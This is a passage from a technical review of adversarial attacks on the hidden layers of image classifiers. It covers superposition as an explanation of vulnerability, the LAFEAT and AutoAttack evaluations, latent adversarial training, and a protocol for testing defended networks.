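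The paper presents this as evidence that ordinary networks are robust, but the attack did not target the blocks that voted, which a hidden-layer attack could do. The experiment does show that an output attack can leave evidence of the true class in the middle of a network whose final answer is nearly always wrong. This fits the overlap figures of Sabour and colleagues, whose output attack left 85% of active units in common at C3 but only 39% at FC7.

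### Why labels and representations give different results

An attack can strongly affect a network's internal representation without having the highest fooling rate. With a budget of 4, PGD fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of images, and FDA fooled it on 97.8%. PGD also did slightly better on ResNet-152, while FDA did better on Inception-v3. Both attacks were also tested on a network defended by adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar class scores to clean and perturbed versions of an image. With a budget of 8, PGD fooled this network on 85.0% of images, and FDA fooled it on 80.0%.

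A small change in a hidden layer's activations can change the predicted class, while a larger one can leave it the same, because the last layer of the network computes each class score as a weighted sum of activations. To change the prediction, an attack only has to reverse the order of two scores. Suppose a layer has three activations, 1.0, 0.9 and 0, where the first is the score for "cat", the second is the score for "dog" and the third affects neither. If the first two swap values, the prediction changes, although the cosine distance between the old and new activations is below 0.01. If the third rises to 3 instead, the distance is 0.59 and the prediction stays the same.

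ResNet-152, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 2,048 activations, so the activations can change in at least 1,049 independent directions without affecting any difference between two scores. A captioning network that uses the same activations may depend on some of those directions. A hidden-layer attack uses part of its perturbation budget to change the activations in these directions, which would not help an output attack.

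Ganeshan and colleagues proposed two measures that fall between these extremes. One is the rank of the original class after the attack, and the other is the rank of the newly predicted class before it. Larger numbers mean more damage. The table gives the averages over fooled images for ResNet-152 with a budget of 4.

| Attack | Fooling rate | New rank of the original class | Old rank of the new class |
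|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.5% | 247 | 21 |
| PGD, least likely class | 88.2% | 90 | 594 |
| FDA | 97.7% | 380 | 413 |

Ordinary PGD tends to change the prediction to a class that the network already ranked fairly high. When PGD targets the least likely class, the new prediction is a class that originally ranked much lower, but the original class keeps a fairly high rank. On most images, FDA both produces an unlikely new prediction and gives the original class a low rank, although it fools the network on slightly fewer images than ordinary PGD. These ranks depend only on the class scores, so they can't replace a test such as captioning.

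### Superposition as an explanation

None of these measurements explains why activations are so easy to move. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed an explanation from interpretability research, which studies how networks represent information. In this field, a feature is a property that the network represents, such as a striped texture, and not a single channel or feature map. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and a layer's activations are approximately a sum of these directions:

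$$h=\sum_i a_i f_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how strongly it is present.

A layer with $n$ activations can have at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, the network represents more than $n$ features, so some of their directions overlap. When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions also appear slightly active, which is called interference. This usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any given image. A ReLU with a negative bias can also remove small false signals.

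An attacker can add up many such signals. Suppose 200 features each have a direction whose inner product with a target feature's direction is 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the target, which the ReLU can suppress. Raising all 200 adds 1.0, which may be as much as the real feature would produce. The sign step is effective in a linear model for the same reason, with pixels in place of features. The errors can then accumulate from layer to layer.

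Gorton and Lewis first tested the link between vulnerability and the number of features a model represents in small models whose true features they knew. These models compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the models represented more of them and generally became more vulnerable, though vulnerability dropped when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, so the link ran in both directions in these models.

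Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to convert a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then to reconstruct the activations accurately from that list. Each entry in the list has a direction in activation space and is a candidate feature.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks and counted the active entries for clean and attacked images. The table gives averages over 100,000 images for each condition.

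| Part of ResNet18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 |

PGD activated 2.8 times as many candidate features in the last stage, as we would expect if it exploited interference there. (A later revision of the paper corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the differences.) But both attacks targeted the output, so the experiment does not show whether a hidden-layer attack produces the same pattern.

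FGSM complicates the explanation because it also often causes errors, yet it raised the count in the last stage by less than 2%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that iterated attacks are better at exploiting interference that has built up in deeper layers. The count may instead reflect how unusual the activations are, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may need many more entries to describe strange ones, whether or not the network uses superposition. A control with noise or other unusual images would help separate the two explanations.

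Gorton and Lewis also found that autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately with the same number of active entries. They took this as a sign of less superposition and said they could think of no other cause. Adversarial training might instead make activations vary along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

### Evidence against a simple link

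Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction that adversarial training should reduce superposition. They measured the share $p_i$ of a sparse autoencoder's total activation that belongs to each entry, and defined the number of effective features as

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

Four entries with equal shares of the activation count as four effective features, so $F=4$. If one entry has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of units in the layer. In small models with known features, this measure correlated strongly with the true amount of superposition ($r=0.94$).

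In networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased both robustness and the number of effective features when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity. The number of effective features fell when the task was complex or capacity was limited.

This contradicts Gorton and Lewis's interpretation as a general rule, since a network can become more robust while its measured superposition increases. It is still compatible with their measurements on ResNet18, because ImageNet is a demanding task for such a small network. But both studies depend on sparse autoencoders, which can be misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests.

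Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided autoencoders by studying the last layer, where each class has a known direction. In a small linear network, the perturbation that most increases the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$, for a given Euclidean length, is proportional to

$$W^{\top}(w_t-w_s),$$

where $W$ maps the input to the hidden layer and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the two class directions. PGD found nearly the same perturbation, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. When the hidden layer was wide enough to give every class a perpendicular direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

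Experiments on the same networks suggest why attacks transfer from one network to another. Stevinson and colleagues trained several copies from different random starting weights and varied how the input features occurred together. When the features were independent, the copies arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The figure rose to 98% when strong correlations forced the copies into nearly the same arrangement. This could also help explain why the same perturbations fool different networks trained on similar photographs, although photographs don't allow such a clean test.

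For images, they trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. For each attack on CIFAR-10, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed each class score and how much each class direction overlapped with $w_t-w_s$. Excluding the source and target classes, the correlation between the two measurements was 0.89 when the narrow layer had only two units for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten.

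Interference between classes seems to determine what an attack looks like when the layer is narrow, but networks remain vulnerable without much of it. Shi and colleagues report that their networks' adversarial robustness remained low and roughly constant as the width of the layer varied, even at widths with less interference. Stevinson and colleagues likewise conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they do not conclude that it is necessary. Their main results concern output attacks and class directions, and extending them to earlier layers would again require an estimate of the features.

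### Rival explanations

In an older explanation, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks rely on non-robust features in the training data, patterns that help predict the class of clean images but that small perturbations can reverse. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines this idea with superposition. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so fewer features have to share dimensions.

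Elimadi tested the account in the same kind of small model that Gorton and Lewis used. Of the 100 input features, 30 were robust, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 were non-robust, with values multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training removed all 70 non-robust features and no others at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinary training removed none of the non-robust features at the two highest sparsity levels.

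The size of the attack makes this agreement less surprising. Its Euclidean budget was 10% of the average length of the input, or roughly 1 for these data. That is about five times the largest value a non-robust feature could take, so an attack could easily overwhelm any such feature. The model shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not that features in photographs divide so neatly into two groups.

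Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to patterns in the data that are fragile in themselves. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with those that determine the class. They also see linearity as a partial explanation, because it makes gradient attacks possible, while the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive.

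The more recent reviews are cautious. Shi and colleagues accept that controlled experiments link shared directions to vulnerability, but consider it unresolved how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks generally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says superposition itself is still a hypothesis for large language models. It adds that methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition, so finding such features does not prove that superposition exists.

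Learned features alone also can't explain the random-weight experiment by Sabour and colleagues. Untrained Caffenet had no learned features to put into superposition, yet when its weights were orthonormal, an attacker could bring its FC7 activations as close to a guide image's, in relative terms, as those of the trained network. Superposition might still explain why a trained network gives a wrong answer once its activations have moved, but a theory of why they move so easily also has to account for untrained networks.

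## Testing defended networks and reading the result

A network that keeps its accuracy under an output attack may be robust, or the attack may have missed harmful pixel changes. If the gradient of the output loss is zero or points in a useless direction, PGD fails and the network looks robust. A hidden-layer objective supplies a different gradient, so it can help expose such cases.

### Uninformative gradients

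The simplest cause is saturation. Suppose a network scores the true class 120 above every other class. The softmax then gives each wrong class a probability of about $e^{-120}$, or $10^{-52}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed loss and its gradient are zero everywhere nearby, so PGD never leaves its starting point. The network may still be fragile. If the lead of 120 equals $200h$, where $h$ is a hidden activation of 0.6, any pixel change that lowers $h$ to −0.1 changes the predicted class.

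An objective at the layer containing $h$ avoids this problem, because backpropagation starts there and never passes through the saturated scores. One such objective is the loss of a small classifier whose lead is $5h$. This classifier gives the true class a probability of 95% on the clean image, so its loss has an ordinary gradient.

Other defences round the activations, add random noise to them or run an iterative calculation inside the network. These operations can also make gradients zero or erratic. A hidden-layer objective helps only if the operation that disrupts the gradient comes after the attacked layer. If a defence coarsely rounds the pixel values before the first convolution, every objective's gradient passes through the rounding, whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

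An attacker can also fix the output attack directly, as Croce and Hein did by dividing saturated scores by a constant. So when a hidden-layer attack succeeds where plain PGD fails, the reason may be PGD's loss function, and a better output attack might work just as well.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a better attack for testing defended networks. It combines Auto-PGD under two different losses with FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified image, and Square, which changes random square regions and needs only the class scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of these four attacks causes a misclassification. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark of robustness.

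RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The ranking admits only networks that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the pixels, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop. Its maintainers explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

### LAFEAT: small classifiers on the hidden layers

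Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, attacked the hidden layers of defended networks with full access to the weights. They first trained a small classifier on each residual block. It averages every feature map over all positions and computes one score per class from those averages:

$$h_k(x)=W_k\,\mathrm{pool}(F_k(x))+b_k.$$

The defended network stays frozen during this training, including its batch normalisation statistics, so only $W_k$ and $b_k$ change. The attacker then runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss of $h_k$ and tests the resulting image on the original network.

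LAFEAT's loss measures classification error at a hidden layer rather than raw feature divergence. If a pattern moves from the left side of a feature map to the right, the Euclidean distance between the old and new maps may be large, but the map's average, and therefore LAFEAT's loss, stays the same. A small change in a few averages can raise the loss sharply if it crosses the border between two classes. LAFEAT also needs the true label and labelled images to train the classifiers, whereas NRDM needs neither.

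Yu and colleagues ran a ten-step attack on the seventeenth convolutional layer of an ordinarily trained network, using CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes. The activations of the strongest channels moved further and further from their clean values in later layers, and the network misclassified the images.

They then attacked seven defended CIFAR-10 networks one residual block at a time, with 100 steps per block. Perturbations aimed at a single hidden block could cause far more final errors than PGD on the output. Some of these defences had been designed with the hidden layers in mind. Feature scattering, for example, trains on images chosen to maximise the distance between clean and perturbed features.

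The full attack combines the output scores $z_{\text{out}}$ with the scores of one hidden classifier:

$$z=\beta\,\frac{z_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}+(1-\beta)\,\frac{h_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the true class's lead, meaning its score minus the highest score of any wrong class. Dividing the scores by $\sigma$ keeps the loss from saturating, because with ten classes and a scaled lead of 1, the softmax gives the true class a probability between 23% and 73%. The attacker should hold $\sigma$ constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise, with only two classes, the scaled lead would always equal 1 and the loss could never change.

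Once the hidden classifier gives a wrong answer, the attack drops that classifier's term and uses only the network's output. The sign steps use momentum and shrink linearly from $2\epsilon$ to zero. The attacker tries several values of $\beta$ and targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The best hidden layer to attack was the second-to-last residual block in most networks, but the sixth from the end in the network with prototype conformity loss.

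The table gives the accuracy of the seven defences in per cent, with a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Clean images | As first published | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 79.83 | 40.22 | 39.81 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.60 | 69.01 | 36.64 | 36.02 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.70 | 73.13 | 36.45 | 35.24 |
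| Sensible adversarial training | 91.51 | 57.23 | 59.93 | 34.22 | 33.39 |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 93.29 | 78.68 | 78.68 | 13.42 | 11.16 |
| Manifold regularization | 90.84 | 77.68 | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.22 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 89.16 | 32.32 | 19.42 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

PGD overestimated the robustness of all seven networks, leaving their accuracy 19 to 76 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack, which uses no hidden-layer objective, had already broken all of them, and LAFEAT lowered accuracy by at most another 2.3 percentage points. PGD's overestimate is clearest for the network with neural level sets, which lost less than two points under PGD but fell to 40.98% accuracy under FAB alone, which also works from the output.

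LAFEAT beat AutoAttack on all 24 defended networks that Yu and colleagues tested, 20 on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. On the thirteen CIFAR-10 defences missing from the table, the difference was at most 0.4 points. LAFEAT also used fewer forward passes per image, at most 6,000 compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack. These counts exclude training the small classifiers, which the attacker does once per network. A version of LAFEAT with up to 100,000 passes gained at most another 0.1 points.

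The hidden layer's contribution to LAFEAT's strength is harder to measure. Yu and colleagues switched four ingredients on and off: the hidden layer, the scaled loss, the shrinking steps and the targeting of each wrong class. Adding the hidden layer always lowered average accuracy over 14 defences more than adding any other missing ingredient. But seven of those defences were the ones in the table, whose output gradients are especially misleading.

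On a network with ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, PGD reduced accuracy to 47.06%, LAFEAT without a hidden layer to 41.21%, and LAFEAT with one to 41.05%. Nearly all of the improvement over PGD therefore came from LAFEAT's other components. Hidden-layer objectives seem to help most when the output gradient is flawed and to add little when it is already informative.

### The ranking in 2026

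Six of the seven defences are in the ranking, with the AutoAttack accuracies given above. In 2024 they ranked between 82nd and 92nd out of 95, with an undefended network last. They are unlikely to have moved up since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended networks in the same CIFAR-10 track, none newer than 2024, with an average accuracy of 53.44% under AutoAttack.

The leader, MeanSparse, is 75.28% accurate under attack and 93.6% accurate on clean images. Bunzel found that the defended networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

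AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. One entry adds a block based on differential equations to an existing defended network, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. Accuracy fell to 64.20% when testers also tried perturbations computed on the original network, without the block. The block had apparently hidden some of the useful gradients without removing the underlying weakness. Another entry keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when testers ran the gradient-free Square attack with 30 restarts. In both cases AutoAttack's own checks had flagged the result as possibly unreliable. RobustBench therefore welcomes adaptive attacks, which testers design against a particular defence, as a complement to AutoAttack.

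### Training the hidden layers to resist

If hidden layers are a weak point, a defender could train them to resist. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, first measured how weak they are. They split a network at layer $k$, changed the activations there directly and ran only the remaining layers. Their attack was PGD with an L-infinity limit on the activations instead of the pixels:

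$$\epsilon_k\ \propto\ \operatorname{mean}_x\,\|F_k(x')-F_k(x)\|_\infty,$$

where $x'$ is an image perturbed by an ordinary output attack. In adversarially trained networks, the layers after the split were less robust than the network as a whole. Accuracy generally fell as the split moved deeper, then recovered in the last few layers.

This test overstates what an attacker can do with pixels. The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change in any activation, and the limit then lets every activation change by that much. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, and a pixel attack moves one of them by 1 and the others by 0.01, a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.05. The limit would allow all 1,000 to move by 1, a change of length 31.6. There may be no image, within the pixel budget or at all, that produces such activations.

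Kumari and colleagues also built an attack that stays within the pixel budget. It finds a harmful change in the activations, searches for pixel changes that reproduce it, and repeats both steps. On CIFAR-10 this left 47.46% accuracy, compared with 47.41% for PGD, and on CIFAR-100 it left 22.87%, compared with 23.01%. The gain was larger only on MNIST, at 90.78% compared with 92.52%. Much of the weakness measured in the activations therefore seems impossible to exploit by changing only the pixels, although a better search might exploit more of it.

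Training against these changes still helped. The method, latent adversarial training, further trains an adversarially trained network on two losses, one for perturbed images and one for perturbed activations at a chosen layer. The table compares it with the same amount of further adversarial training, using PGD with 100 steps.

| Dataset | Under PGD: adversarial training | Under PGD: latent training | Clean: adversarial training | Clean: latent training |
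|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 53.04% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 26.41% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 59.97% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 groups of classes) | 16.04% | 20.11% | 91.83% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 93.31% | 98.40% | 98.38% |

Adding Gaussian noise to the activations instead of adversarial changes had almost no effect on CIFAR-10, so the direction of the changes matters. These gains were measured with PGD, which may overestimate them. AutoAttack later reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 49.12%, about four points lower than PGD had. A network of the same design with ordinary adversarial training has 44.04% accuracy in the ranking. The two figures come from separate training efforts, but they suggest that a gain of about five points remains under the stronger attack.

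Yu and colleagues tried a related form of training, in which small classifiers on the hidden blocks also learn from perturbed images. Accuracy on clean images rose from 79.56% to 83.53%, but accuracy under their attacks rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Yu and colleagues changed only the pixels, while Kumari and colleagues also changed the activations, including in ways that changes to the pixels may not be able to produce.

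### DeepDefense and the need for adapted attacks

A more recent layer-wise defence shows how hard such claims are to judge without an attack designed for them. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with an added penalty at each of its first three layers:

$$1-\cos\big(F_k(x),\ \nabla_{F_k}\ell\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. The penalty is zero when the gradient of the loss points in the same direction as the activations. In that case any small change at right angles to the activations leaves the loss the same, to a first approximation.

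The basic version of the idea applies the penalty to the pixels. If the gradient is then parallel to the image and the pixel values run from −1 to 1, as in these experiments, a sign step brightens the light pixels and darkens the dark ones. This mostly raises the contrast, which rarely changes what the image shows. FGSM would fail because its gradient points in a harmless direction, even if a more thorough search could find a harmful one nearby.

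The results contain several signs of this. The table gives accuracy in per cent on images that all the networks classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.42 | 53.17 | 77.86 |
| PGD | 8.28 | 24.62 | 74.57 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.12 | 42.52 | 57.82 |
| Square (no gradients) | 8.13 | 27.90 | 57.25 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 0.00 | 28.04 | 19.35 |
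| AutoAttack | 86.34 | 87.53 | 86.54 |

Square does much more damage to DeepDefense than PGD does, although PGD uses the network's weights and Square uses only its output scores. If the gradients were informative, PGD should normally do more damage. The targeted version of Auto-PGD, which aims at particular wrong classes, reduces accuracy to 19.35%, lower than for adversarial training.

The AutoAttack row cannot be a correct measure of robustness at the same budget. AutoAttack includes Square, so its figure for the undefended network should be at most about 8%, but the row gives 86%. Either the budget was far smaller or the attack did not run properly.

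Lin and colleagues used standard attacks with the same settings for every network and adapted none of them to the penalty. An adapted attack could train a small classifier on the fourth layer, just beyond the penalised ones, or start from many random points where the alignment is weaker. The alignment is imperfect even on clean images, with a cosine similarity in the first layers of about 0.93 on training images and about 0.53 on test images. Lin and colleagues also warn that this kind of penalty probably gives little protection against attacks that don't use gradients. Until someone runs an adapted attack, the 19.35% is the most informative figure for this network, but the true accuracy under attack may be lower.

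### A test protocol

These cases suggest that testers should choose the budget, layer, objective and number of steps before the final test, using a few images left out of that test, so that other people can interpret the result. Trying 20 layers and reporting only the largest feature divergence is a reasonable way to look for a weak point, but the tester should also report how many layers they tried.

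The number of steps should be large enough for the divergence to level off. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) found in a small trial that the loss stopped improving within 20 steps, then used 60 in the main experiment. Each image also needs several restarts from different noise, and more if the results vary widely.

The raw distance means little by itself, so the tester should measure two others at the same layer. One is the distance that random noise produces when every pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down at random. If the attack keeps the best of ten restarts, the fair comparison is the largest distance from ten draws of noise. The other is the typical distance between two unrelated natural images, which gives a normalised divergence:

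$$R_k=\frac{\|F_k(x')-F_k(x)\|_2}{\operatorname{median}_{a,b}\,\|F_k(a)-F_k(b)\|_2}.$$

A value of 1 means that the attack moved the layer as far as replacing the photograph with another one typically would. Multiplying all the layer's activations by a constant leaves $R_k$ unchanged. Suppose that a test of two layers gives these distances:

| Cause of the change | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
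| Attack | 40 | 900 |
| Random noise, full budget | 5 | 600 |
| A different photograph | 80 | 3,000 |

The attack moves layer A half as far as a different photograph would and eight times as far as noise. At layer B the raw distance is much larger, but it is only 0.3 times the distance for a different photograph and 1.5 times the distance for noise. Layer B is mostly sensitive to noise in general, and the attack's choice of direction adds little.

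The tester should compute $R_k$ at every layer, including those the attack did not target, because a change may grow or disappear before it reaches the output. The tester should also record how often the predicted class changed and how much the attack harmed any other task that reuses the features. FDA's captioning test showed that two attacks with similar distances at one layer can do very different amounts of damage.

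Every such test should include a strong output attack like AutoAttack, because a network can give wrong answers even when its hidden layers stay fairly stable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* combines several other attacks using AutoAttack's rule, which counts an image as correct only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 images, with 25 images in common, the combined accuracy is 45%, compared with 60% under either attack alone.

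Some simple checks can reveal a failed search. The largest possible divergence cannot fall when the budget grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, so if the measured divergence drops, the search has missed a better image. Accuracy should also approach zero at very large budgets. More steps should not make the attack weaker if the tester keeps the best image found, and an attack with access to the weights should beat one that uses only the scores.

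Dhawan's experiments illustrate such controls, although they target a decoded output and not a hidden layer. The network, flyvis, models the motion vision of a fruit fly, with connections taken from a map of the fly's brain. The attack alters a film of moving stripes until the decoded direction of motion reverses. Dhawan found the smallest budget that achieves this by repeatedly halving the search range, then added uniform noise of the same size. None of 660 noisy films reversed the decoded direction. As a second control, Dhawan tried an obvious alternative to the attack, overlaying simple stripes that moved the other way. These also reversed the decoded direction, but needed about twice the amplitude in flyvis.

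Dhawan also left out films that the network got wrong before the attack, and compared flyvis with convolutional networks of three sizes. Attacking a convolutional network with the same number of parameters took only about half the perturbation that flyvis required, but the gap largely closed for larger convolutional networks. Testing only the equal-sized network would have made it easy to attribute the whole difference to the fly's wiring.

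### When a large divergence is a fault

A network with zero divergence would be useless, because its hidden activations would never change and it could not tell any two images apart. A large change may also lie mostly in directions that the class scores ignore. A change is a fault when it harms something people use the network for, such as a classification, a caption or a comparison of two faces. If $R_k$ is 0.8, the layer's activations can move a long way, but the tester still has to show that the movement does harm.

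*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test image activates above a threshold. The idea comes from software testing, where a test can't find a mistake in a line of code it never runs. DeepXplore uses gradients to change images so that they activate new units and make several similar networks give different outputs.

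Coverage describes a whole set of test images, while feature divergence describes the change in one image. If a test set already activates 90 of a layer's 100 units, an attack can completely rearrange those 90 activations without raising coverage. Both measures use internal activity as a sign of possible faults, which worked poorly for coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a term to existing attacks that rewards activating more varied units. Higher coverage led to fewer detected faults, images that were less natural, and errors concentrated in fewer classes. Their result does not apply directly to feature divergence, but it is a good reason to check that higher divergence goes with more actual errors before using it as a score.

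### When a small divergence is evidence of stability

A search can only show that a certain amount of change is possible. If it finds little change, the layer may be stable or the search may have failed, as PGD did on the defended networks above. To show that a layer is stable, a tester needs a certified bound, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the layer's output by more than a stated amount.

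The simplest method is to track the range of every value through the network. In the two-pixel network from earlier, a budget of 0.4 lets each pixel value range from 0.1 to 0.9. The first activation, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, can then range from 0.2 to 1.8, and the second, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$, from 0 to 1.7. They can differ from their clean values of 1.0 and 0.5 by at most 0.8 and 1.2, so the squared distance cannot exceed $0.8^2+1.2^2=2.08$.

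The earlier runs reached only 0.25 and 0.8, but the true maximum is 1.44. An attack gives a lower bound on this maximum, and the proof gives an upper bound. The upper bound is too high because the proof treats the two activations as independent, although no single perturbation moves both to their extremes. In a deep network these errors build up from layer to layer, and the bound often becomes too loose to be useful.

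Training a network for tight bounds can close the gap between proven accuracy and accuracy under attack. One small five-layer network in the RobustBench ranking is proven to classify 32.24% of the test images correctly, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, nearly 55 points below the best undefended network and the largest such difference in Bunzel's comparison for this track. These proofs also cover only the predicted class. The hidden-layer activations may still change a lot, so a task that reuses those layers would need its own bound.

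### Comparing layers and networks

Normalised scores are easier to compare, but they still depend on the images used to normalise them. Photographs of ten kinds of object may lie closer together in a layer than photographs of a thousand kinds, which would raise $R_k$ for the same attack. The scale also depends on how similar a network's activations are for different clean images, as with the distance ratios of Sabour and colleagues. Testers should therefore use the same natural images for every network and publish the raw distances with the normalised ones.

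A sensible choice of perturbation size can still reverse a comparison between networks. Dhawan tested how often a perturbation computed on one network also reversed another network's answer. When each perturbation was just large enough to work on its source network, 15% transferred between versions of flyvis and 29% between convolutional networks of the same size. When all perturbations had the same budget, 61% transferred between versions of flyvis and 50% between the convolutional networks.

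Testers can depend less on the scale of the activations by finding the smallest pixel budget at which an attack on a layer has a chosen effect, such as a 10% drop in caption quality. Pixel values mean the same thing for every network that takes the same images, so these budgets are easier to compare than distances inside the networks. The budgets still depend on how well each search worked. A network with misleading gradients will seem to need a large budget, so the checks for failed searches are just as important here.
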